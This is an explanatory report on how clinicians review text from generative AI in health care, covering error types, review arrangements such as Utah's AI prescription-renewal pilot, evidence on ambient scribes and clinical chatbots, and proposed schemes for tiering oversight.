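# Human review of generative AI in health care: safeguards, error detection and trust

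## What human review of generative AI means and what the evidence consists of

Human review of generative AI in health care means that a clinician or another qualified person checks text that an AI system has written for use in a patient's care. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce new text in response to a request. Hospitals and clinics use them to draft visit notes, letters and replies to patients, to summarise records and to suggest diagnoses. The models make mistakes, and most of these uses depend on a clinician to catch them.

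Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example of what human review involves. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her clinic about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant.

The error in that draft is an omission, meaning that it lacks something clinically relevant that it should contain, in this case a question. Everything it does say could still be true. A hallucination is content that reads plausibly but is false, or that neither the patient's record nor the medical evidence supports. Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health, encountered one in a draft that assured a patient she had had a hepatitis B vaccine, although the software had no access to her vaccination records (New York Times reporting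 from 2024, relayed by Futurism). A guardrail, which is a technical limit on what the system takes in, generates or releases, might prevent that error, for instance by blocking any statement about vaccines when the system has no vaccination record to draw on. Otherwise the doctor has to notice the error, and the risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography experiment in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

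The pregnancy case may not be a success for human review. In the study behind it, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) could not use their models on live messages at the hospital network. They instead generated drafts and compared them with replies that clinicians had written, so the physician who asked about pregnancy may never have seen the draft's advice about diet. Anyone relying on review needs to know whether the same physician would have thought to ask after reading a fluent paragraph about something else.

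### Three review arrangements

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes systems that cannot proceed without a person (human in the loop) from systems that a person monitors and may interrupt (human on the loop). For patient safety, it is more useful to ask whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect, reviews it after the AI has finished a piece of work alone, or reviews only a sample afterwards.

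A pilot programme in Utah uses versions of all three in turn. The state announced in January 2026 that a system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the system as based on a large language model. It covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment.

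According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. (The law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean far more checking.) Approval of every output is the only arrangement that can stop any error before it reaches a patient, but it stops only the errors that the reviewer recognises, and it takes reading time even when the output is correct. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. Clinicians in a simulation needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, according to *For the record*, a review of tools that record consultations and write them up. At that rate, a million notes would take 75,000 hours of editing every week. Hospitals buy these tools to save time, and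 Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that careful reading then comes to seem like an obstacle in a workflow built for speed.

With later sign-off, the AI works alone and a clinician then authorises the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of the diagnostic system AMIE that interviews the patient. A guardrail keeps it from giving individual medical advice, and a primary care physician later authorises the clinical decision. The physician can stop a wrong diagnosis before it reaches the patient, but an incomplete interview is harder to fix. If the AI never asked about pregnancy, the summary probably won't show the omission, so the physician has to think of the question unprompted and go back to the patient.

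In Utah's second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, sign-off comes later still, with physicians reviewing every renewal decision after it is made. Healthesystems points out that the contract does not indicate that physicians still review decisions beforehand. The patient may already have taken the tablets by the time a reviewer finds a bad renewal, cancels it and calls them.

Afterwards, according to Dinsmore, reviewers check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions, so a wrong renewal has about a 90% chance of going unchecked. The purpose of sampling is to estimate how often the system fails and to notice if it gets worse. If a share *p* of renewals is wrong and reviewers examine *n* of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong renewal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one renewal in 100 is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing an error.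 If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10%, and reviewers would have to examine about 3,000 renewals for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At a 10% sampling rate, the system would by then have issued 30,000 renewals, about 30 of them wrong. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see.

By the same arithmetic, if physicians checked 250 renewals in the first phase and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence.

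### Why generated text is harder to check than a risk score

Hospitals used prediction software long before language models, and they could check its predictions against patients' recorded outcomes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 facts known before an operation to predict outcomes such as death or complications. When there is no outcome to compare with, experts can sometimes supply an agreed answer. For example, researchers checked a model that reads retinal photographs against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists on each image.

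A generated paragraph has no single correct version to check it against, because many different paragraphs would be acceptable. Seegmiller and colleagues split a clinician's reply into sentences and used a model to find which of them a draft already contained. They then calculated how much of the draft could stay (precision, *P*) and how much of the clinician's reply the draft already covered (recall, *R*). The combined score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), estimates how much editing the draft saves. The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, or about a quarter of the edits. The researchers also collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 partly synthetic messages, and one clinician's reply scored 0.24 when treated as a draft for another's.

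A colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the software's. Reviewers therefore cannot find errors by asking whether a reply is what they would have written, since the answer will nearly always be no. The software may still be worse than a colleague, because the score does not distinguish harmless differences from dangerous ones.

Some differences did follow a pattern. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2% of their drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. These were small open models, well behind current ones, so the exact figures are probably out of date. But as in the nausea case, the models tended to give an explanation where a doctor would first have asked a question.

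Errors in a language model's output can be hard to spot because its wrong sentences read as smoothly as its right ones, while a tired colleague's confused note often looks confused. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) explain that the models predict patterns of language, and that a coherent sentence is not necessarily correct. Experts also find the errors hard to classify. In a 2025 study that Heydari and Alavi include, Kim and colleagues found only moderate agreement among evaluators on the type of hallucination and its level of risk.

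An omission is harder to notice than a hallucination because there is no false sentence for the reviewer to question. Abou Mrad and colleagues imagine a consultation note in which every sentence is true, but the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns is missing. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to remember the conversation, perhaps at the end of a day of similar ones, or go back to a recording or transcript. A nurse or second doctor who was not in the room has only the note to work from.

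### What the evidence consists of

There is a great deal of research on clinical language models, but most of it does not involve patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, about 3.2 per day. They used language models to help sort the studies, which may have introduced errors into the counts.

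| Kind of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| of which prospective randomised trials | 19 | 0.4% |

At least a quarter of the studies had sample sizes under 30. The use of real patient care data has probably increased a little. An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues, summarised in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, found such data in only 5% of 519 evaluations, though the two reviews may have defined it differently. These counts cover studies of language models in general, and a study can use real records without involving a human reviewer, so there is even less evidence on human checking. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with the models and called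 the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

Literature reviews contain plenty of guidance on human oversight, but most of it is recommendation rather than evidence. Heydari and Alavi screened 2,051 records and included 21 sources on medical hallucinations, of which five were empirical studies and 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion. They conclude that human oversight "remains essential", but the passage of their results on human-in-the-loop use cites only four opinion papers and a general review. The five empirical studies mainly tested models and technical fixes, such as having the model answer from retrieved documents. Heydari and Alavi say that they did not base conclusions about effectiveness on opinion papers, and they call for experiments that compare models of human oversight.

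*Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a review of AI in ear, nose and throat medicine, warns that clinicians overtrust automated outputs but also calls continuous physician supervision essential. If clinicians do overtrust these outputs, they may miss errors when supervising, so this safeguard needs testing more than most.

Many reviews recommend human oversight that nobody has tested, partly because oversight is already the rule. Doctors sign for what goes into the record, and the World Health Organization holds that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, as the compliance guide *The EU AI Act* explains to hospitals. Recommending a check also seems cautious, and a review can only summarise the literature it finds. The advice may well be correct, but these papers seldom specify how oversight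 should be arranged, how long reviewers should spend reading, or what miss rate (the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer lets through uncorrected) is acceptable, so a hospital cannot tell whether it is following the advice.

Questionnaires get closer to practice, but they cannot measure the errors that reviewers miss. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 91.8% of physicians reported that they had encountered AI hallucinations. This shows that the problem is familiar, but not how many hallucinations the same physicians failed to notice. Online discussions have the same limitation. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 64 Reddit threads to propose that review becomes vulnerable when the responsible person lacks the information, time or authority to check. This is a sensible hypothesis, which the paper presents as one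 to test.

Records from live use show what reviewers did to real drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. The edit rate is a poor measure of safety because an edit may remove a dangerous error or only reword a stiff greeting. Better evidence comes from comparing errors before and after review. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This large reduction shows that review can work, but it is unclear how far the result applies to language models, because hallucinations, unlike many misheard words, usually leave a sentence that still makes sense.

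To measure a miss rate directly, researchers need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to ensure this is to plant them. In a simulation, they can give clinicians drafts with known errors, randomly vary the review time or the warnings shown, and count the errors clinicians miss. Such an experiment can establish cause and effect. But the participants know they are in a study, errors are usually more frequent than in a clinic, and no patient depends on the result.

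Only a randomised trial in real care can show whether patients end up safer, because assigning clinicians or patients by chance makes other explanations for a difference in outcomes unlikely. A trial that compares reviewed AI drafts with no AI measures the combined effect of the AI and the review. To isolate the effect of the review, a trial would have to vary the review itself, and few ethics committees would allow a group with no review for risky uses. Utah's phases do vary the review, but they run one after another without randomisation, so a change in the software or the patients could explain any difference between them. During the first phase, Doctronic must report each month how many renewals it accepted and denied and what the overseeing physician decided. Those reports will show how often physicians overruled the system, but a wrong renewal that the physician also approved will count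 as agreement.

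## Where clinicians use language models and what there is to check

Most American physicians now use AI somewhere in their work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the share as 81%, but that figure combines two groups. In the first are the 72% of physicians who had brought at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice. The other 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered, which leaves them in a poor position to review the output. The share of definite users was 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The leading uses mostly produce text:

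| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The categories overlap, since a tool that drafts visit notes could fit the second or third row. The survey asked about AI in general, so some of the translation and diagnosis tools may not be language models. Physicians reported an average of 2.3 uses each, up from 1.1 in 2023, so one physician may have to check several kinds of output in a day.

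British general practitioners (GPs) report less use. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 GPs. A quarter had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20% a year earlier. Of those 249 users, 35% used it to write up appointments, 27% to suggest possible diagnoses and 24% to suggest treatment options. In a larger poll, described in the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025), 28% of 2,108 GPs used AI tools. Both surveys relied on GPs who chose to respond. Use has probably grown since.

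Usage logs, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes how about 950,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. They sent it about 270 million questions in two and a half years, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Of the questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026), which also points out that the study didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether they improved care.

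Research on live use has lagged far behind. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed studies of language models in real clinical settings up to April 2025 and found only four that qualified. Larger studies of note-writing tools have appeared since, but for most other uses a hospital has to work out for itself what can go wrong and how a reviewer would notice.

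### Ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. The software can make mistakes both when it turns speech into text and when it selects what belongs in the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. Most clinicians would notice those errors, but the scribe also inserted advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient had described a history of cancer, which would look normal in many notes.

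In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians graded 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits in July and August 2024 (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. Another 9.3% included parts of the conversation that the AI scribe had misattributed or should have left out. In 5.3% of drafts, the physician rated an error as a potentially serious or imminent risk if uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, one included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and one left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

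The 31 physicians in the pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months. If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the AI drafts contained a serious error, or about 13 per physician. The real number may be higher, because the physicians graded from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and could not report a missing detail that they had forgotten themselves. Newer AI scribes may make fewer errors.

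Physicians in the pilot changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. Many of the unedited drafts may have needed no edits, since 68% of the graded drafts had no reported problems. The editing data cover 960 notes, but Taylor and colleagues do not match them to the graded errors, so the data cannot show whether the physicians fixed the dangerous ones.

Researchers disagree about how these drafts compare with human notes. *For the record* reports that AI notes score well for organisation and thoroughness on standard quality scales, and that reviewers often prefer them. In contrast, a Veterans Health Administration study had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's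 *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale. The recordings were harder than average. NEJM Clinician notes that two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. But these conditions also occur in clinics, and a hospital should test a scribe on recordings like its own.

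Ontario's tests of AI scribes for purchase show that the products can vary in accuracy. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that evaluators had found inaccurate notes from most of the 20 vendors that the province approved. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), more than half of the vendors' tools produced incorrect medical information, 45% hallucinated and 30% left information out. These are shares of vendors, so they do not measure how often any one tool fails. Consultant Will Falk objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that better generations of AI had appeared since the evaluation.

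A clinician can check the draft against memory, or against a recording or transcript if the system keeps one. Memory can fail as a check when the patient and clinician need an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged consultations containing 20 interpreter errors, and two scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into the note. Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe reproduced eight and the other all ten. A clinician who does not speak the patient's language remembers the interpreter's version, so a note that repeats the interpreter's error will seem correct. Only someone who understands both languages could find the error, by listening to the recording.

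In a trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), scribes saved physicians little time. The trial randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. Compared with the control group, physicians with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5%, and those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could be chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 for DAX. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so if Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, it would be nearly 80 seconds per scribed note. Correcting a draft in the record system also takes time, so one more minute of careful reading could use up most of that saving. Physicians in both scribe groups reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

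An observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions found a somewhat clearer benefit. According to the summary in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Mass General Brigham adds that adopters saw half an extra patient a week. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, thinks the time savings are too small to explain the falls in burnout that earlier studies reported. A randomised trial in Wisconsin also found less exhaustion, according to Consultant360. Clinicians may find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one while talking to a patient. That benefit could disappear if the hospital fills the saved minutes with more visits.

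An error is hard to undo once the clinician signs the note, because colleagues may then act on it or copy it into later notes. CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario's scribes did not require users to confirm that they had checked the note, and that the auditor recommended making this mandatory. Confirmation would establish who was responsible, though a clinician could still confirm a note without reading it.

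### Record summaries and discharge letters

A model that summarises a record receives some or all of a patient's notes, test results and medication lists. It produces an overview for the next clinician, a discharge letter for the patient's own doctor, or instructions for the patient to take home. The reviewer could in principle check the summary against the whole record, but the summary is meant to save them from reading the record, so in practice they will check only parts of it.

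Reviewers can catch hallucinations by checking a summary's statements against the patient's record, particularly if the software links each statement to its source. This is much less useful for finding omissions, because it only checks what is in the summary. To find omissions, reviewers need a list of what the summary must contain, such as allergies, current drugs, pending test results and follow-up appointments, and have to look for each item in the record.

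Accuracy also depends on the kind of record. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which a language model extracted data from real records and was right 98.72% of the time on structured medication data, but only 77.13% of the time on free text. The model was small and is now badly out of date, so current error rates should be lower. The difference still suggests checking information from free text first, such as a mention in a long paragraph that a doctor stopped a drug, before entries from the medication list.

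A summary can match the record perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an ambient scribe wrongly records that a patient has diabetes, and the physician signs the note. A later summary that lists diabetes will match the record, and a reviewer who checks will find a signed note that supports it. Hospitals that use AI for both notes and summaries could mark which notes began as AI drafts, so that reviewers know when to look for an independent source, such as a blood test.

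A clinician who reads a summary on the ward can still notice a mistake in it when talking to the patient. But by the time someone notices a wrong dose in a discharge letter, the patient may be at home, a GP may have updated the prescription, and the hospital doctor who could have recognised the error may be looking after other patients. Clinicians therefore need to review the letter before it is sent, even though discharge is often when they are under the most pressure to free the bed.

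### Message drafts

To draft a reply to a patient, the model receives the patient's message and, depending on the system, selected parts of the record. The clinician can compare the draft with both. Messages are short, so draft replies are among the easier outputs to check for false statements, if the clinician knows what the model could see. At UNC Health, for example, a clinician who knew that the software could not see vaccination records could have rejected the hepatitis B reassurance without looking anything up.

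An omission like the missing question about pregnancy is harder to catch, even in a short message. Clinicians also complain about tone, length and relevance, but these problems are much less dangerous.

In a study included by Artsi and colleagues, clinicians in gastroenterology, liver medicine and primary care used the drafts 20% of the time on average. They reported less workload and exhaustion, but their time in the inbox did not change significantly. The low rate of use might mean that they were reviewing properly and discarding bad drafts, or that they preferred to write for themselves and ignored drafts regardless of quality. The hospital would have to examine the drafts they accepted to find out which.

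A clinic cannot reliably undo a wrong message after sending it. It can send a correction, but the patient may have already acted on the first message and may not open the second.

### Literature questions

Clinicians increasingly ask language models about medical evidence, sometimes including a patient's details. OpenEvidence answers these questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system gives the model passages from chosen sources to answer from. The clinician sees a short answer with references.

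The references are usually real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations that the service returned to 150 test questions and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not test whether the references supported the answers. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) summarises a JAMA editorial, which warns that the model may still misinterpret a genuine source or apply it to the wrong patient. For example, a trial in otherwise healthy adults may not establish the right dose for someone with kidney failure. To find such an error, the clinician has to open the article and check who was studied.

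There is little agreement on how accurate these answers are. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), relaying NBC News, mentions an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45% of harder medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. Questions that doctors actually ask would make a better test, and *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence. Even with real questions, the grading method matters. In another comparison, physicians ranked answers to 100 real questions without knowing which tool had written them. Ghassemi, a researcher, told JMIR that such overall rankings favour more fluent models.

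Nonalgorithmic reports that between 35% and 88% of the questions clinicians asked OpenEvidence fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to ask, but it makes a wrong answer harder to recognise. These figures probably overstate how unfamiliar the questions were, because the highest share came from emergency medicine, where doctors treat conditions from other fields, such as heart attacks and broken bones, every day. A hospital could still ask for more checking, such as opening the main source or calling a specialist, before a clinician starts an unfamiliar treatment.

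The answer affects the patient when the clinician writes a prescription or decides against a test. If the search isn't noted in the patient's record, a colleague who later questions the decision will not know that AI advice contributed to it.

### Diagnostic suggestions

For help with a diagnosis, a clinician usually types a description of the case into the model, which returns a list of possible conditions with reasons. In the UK survey, 67 GPs, or about 7% of all respondents, had used generative AI for this. Eastern Eye reports that in the Royal College poll, 28% of the GPs who used AI consulted it on difficult clinical decisions.

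There is no sharp line between looking up evidence and asking for a diagnosis. Long, a doctor quoted in The New York Times, began by asking OpenEvidence factual questions and came to treat it as "a consultant, a thought partner". A hospital that approved the software as a reference tool might not reconsider that approval when doctors began discussing their patients with it. Anyone setting up review should therefore ask what staff use a tool for, and ask again a few months later.

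The model may leave out the right diagnosis, or offer a wrong one with persuasive reasons. Its answer also depends on the facts the doctor gives it. A doctor who has not thought of pregnancy will probably not mention the date of the patient's last period, and the model may then agree that the nausea comes from the patient's acid reflux drug. This looks like a second opinion but is based on the same incomplete history.

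A clinician can check a draft note against what the patient said, but has to weigh a suggested diagnosis against the examination, test results and perhaps a colleague's opinion, and the correct answer may take days to emerge. A wrong suggestion is harder to undo when it leads the doctor to stop investigating, for instance by cancelling a scan or sending the patient home. One that only adds a blood test is usually less serious, though unnecessary tests have costs and risks too.

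### Chatbots that speak to patients

When a chatbot answers patients directly, no clinician reads the text before the patient does. Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues (2026), in *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, tested a chatbot that explains laboratory and other test results. It received the result and the patient's question, and was instructed to rely only on the results provided and never to invent any. The 131 adults who completed the survey gave it a mean usability score of 81 out of 100, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

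Apart from some initial checks, nobody recorded the chatbot's answers or systematically reviewed them for errors. The satisfaction scores therefore do not show how often it was wrong, and patients who need help understanding a test result are not well placed to judge. In the study's example, a patient asks how worried to be about polyps in the colon. Tai-Seale and colleagues explain that a benign result was reassuring, but that the size of one polyp meant the patient needed continued surveillance, which an accurate, kind and readable answer could still fail to mention.

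The vendor has since begun to test the chatbot on thousands of simulated conversations. An LLM judge (a language model that grades the output of another) scores them for quality and safety, and people audit some of the scores. These tests can expose common problems before launch, but simulated patients may not ask what real ones do, so a hospital also needs to keep the real conversations and read a sample.

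A clinician can be more closely involved in the conversation with the patient. Artsi and colleagues describe a trial with 2,164 outpatients in which nurses worked either alone or with a chatbot. With the chatbot, repeated questions fell from 14.4% to 3.2% and patients showed fewer negative emotions. Because these results come from nurses and the chatbot working together, they would be weak evidence for removing the nurse.

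A patient can act on an answer as soon as they read it, so a reviewer who finds a mistake in the log the next morning may be too late.

### Use outside hospital approval

Many clinicians use chatbots that no hospital has chosen. In the UK survey, 71% of the GPs who used generative AI had used ChatGPT, while 18% had used Heidi Health, a medical scribe. Among all the GPs surveyed, 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use, only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had received no training in it from their employer. In the Royal College poll, 11% of GPs used only tools they had obtained themselves, and another 4% combined these with tools from their practice. Together, these two groups made up more than half of the GPs who used AI.

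Some of these doctors have hardly any institution to set rules for them. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 44% of respondents were partners or principals, who typically run their own practices. Hospitals formally have more control, but American doctors often bypass the IT departments that would normally vet a tool (Stanford Medicine, 2026). MaineHealth, a US health system, tells its doctors not to enter protected patient information into OpenEvidence, according to Boing Boing.

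That rule protects privacy, but a clinician who removes details from a case may also remove the one that would have changed the answer. A consumer chatbot usually cannot look up the missing detail in the patient's record. The hospital has no log of the question or the answer, cannot estimate an error rate and may not hear when the company changes the model. If the clinician pastes the text into a letter, it looks like the clinician's own writing, so a colleague has no reason to check it for hallucinations.

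A ban may not solve this. In the UK survey, GPs whose employers prohibited generative AI were more likely to report using it. Only 35 respondents reported a ban, and employers may have imposed it because staff were already using the tools, so this does not show that bans encourage use. Offering an approved alternative is not enough either. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario found that the government's one approved chatbot accounted for 6% of staff use of generative AI websites between April and August 2025, and unapproved ones accounted for the rest. These were civil servants rather than clinicians, and the government had not blocked many of the unsafe sites. But a hospital that counts only the tools it has bought could also miss unapproved use. It would do better to ask staff which tools they use and for which patients' care, without threatening to punish them.

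## Deciding how much review a use needs and who answers for it

Once a hospital knows which tools its staff use, it has to decide how much checking each one gets. Clinicians don't have time to read every output carefully, and careful reading is the wrong check for some of them. In *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, Akgün and Akgün (2026) propose sorting AI outputs into four tiers, each with its own form of verification.

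### Four output tiers

| Tier | Output | Example | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft or summary | A referral letter assembled from the patient's record | A clinician reviews it before sending |
| 2 | Reminder or checklist item | A flag that a patient on long-term steroids has had no bone density scan | A traceable source, and a log of whether the clinician acted |
| 3 | Hypothesis or suggestion | Possible diagnoses for unexplained lung disease | Independent clinical validation, and a written reason for accepting or rejecting it |
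| 4 | Evidence claim | A statement that a patient must not take two drugs together | A citation to primary evidence, and a formal audit by the institution |

The hospital's AI governance committee assigns the tier before the tool goes live, based on its intended use and the riskiest output it might produce.

Suppose a hospital buys a tool to write referral letters and places it in Tier 1. A doctor requests a letter about a patient with breathlessness and a dry cough, and the draft ends with an unrequested suggestion of interstitial lung disease (inflammation or scarring of the lungs). Under Tier 1, the doctor checks the letter against the record, finds both symptoms there, and signs, even though heart failure can also cause them.

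Under Akgün and Akgün's rules, the unrequested diagnosis moves the whole interaction up to Tier 3. The system flags the exchange in its audit trail and alerts the clinical team. The doctor has to assess the diagnosis using the examination, the scan and the lung function tests, and record why they kept or removed the sentence. If the draft also warned that one of the patient's drugs was dangerous in lung disease, the interaction would move to Tier 4, and the doctor would need a source for the warning.

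A user can cause the same shift by asking a summarising tool which diagnosis fits the symptoms. The doctor who came to treat OpenEvidence as a consultant had made this shift. A hospital could notice it without waiting for someone to mention it if it kept a log of questions and had a rule for escalation.

The rule works only if the software or the clinician recognises when a draft becomes a suggestion. Akgün and Akgün give examples of telltale phrases, such as "Based on clinical evidence" at the start of a sentence. A model can also imply a diagnosis without one, for instance by leaving out facts that count against that diagnosis.

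The tiers are also a poor guide to danger. A draft note belongs in Tier 1, for which Akgün and Akgün recommend "a quick review", yet about one in 20 of the graded drafts in the Davis pilot of AI scribes contained a potentially serious error. A claimed drug interaction belongs in Tier 4, but a pharmacist may need only a minute to look it up. The tiers are more useful for choosing the kind of check than for deciding how long it should take.

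Akgün and Akgün partly make up for this by asking separately whether anyone can trace the output to a source, what could go wrong if it is false, and whether the hospital could undo the resulting decision. A wrong drug dose in a discharge letter could cause serious harm that is hard to undo, so a hospital could check a letter that lists doses more closely than an ordinary draft.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, start from the consequences of a mistake. They would have hospitals consider four things:

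- how severe the harm would be
- how urgent and how irreversible the next step is
- how uncertain the output is, or how far it conflicts with the clinician's assessment
- whether bias in the model could put some groups of patients at a disadvantage.

A reversible task with little uncertainty gets a brief check. For a riskier task, physicians must reason independently and attest to their decision, and the most serious cases may need a second reviewer. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a model drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function. The dose looks plausible but may not reflect recent adjustments or the trend in laboratory results. The physician makes the final decision, with a focused review by colleagues such as a pharmacist.

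Hospitals that borrow from both schemes need to be careful, because the same tier number can mean different things. In Akgün and Akgün's scheme, Tier 3 is for suggestions that a clinician must validate independently. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, Tier 3 is for routine steps, such as scheduling a follow-up, that the software may carry out within preset rules. Their Tier 0 is for decisions that only a physician may make.

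Both schemes are proposals without evidence that they reduce harm to patients. Akgün and Akgün suggest an experiment that would randomly give clinicians either a general instruction to oversee simulated AI outputs or an instruction fitted to the tier, then compare how many errors each group found. If the general instruction worked just as well, hospitals could avoid much of the classification work.

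### Review that exists only on paper

A policy that promises human oversight may not lead anyone to check anything. Akgün and Akgün call this an "epistemic placebo", meaning a measure that creates a documented appearance of oversight but lacks at least one of four elements:

- a designated reviewer who is competent in the field
- a specified process with defined decision points
- enforceable consequences when people do not follow it
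- an auditable record of what reviewers did and what came of it.

Auditors can check for a named reviewer with the authority to override the system, and for a record of whether that person accepted, changed or rejected each output. The Ontario auditor recommended that clinicians be required to confirm AI-drafted notes. This would identify the reviewer, but a record of the confirmation alone would not show what the clinician had decided about the draft.

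A hospital can pass this test and still have poor review. A qualified cardiologist could follow the process, record "accepted" on 200 notes and miss a wrong dose in ten of them. Detecting poor review requires counting the errors that reviewers miss, because the test only detects whether review is missing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same range, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. The checklist is a sensible place to start because it takes little work and confirms that there is a reviewer whose miss rate can be measured.

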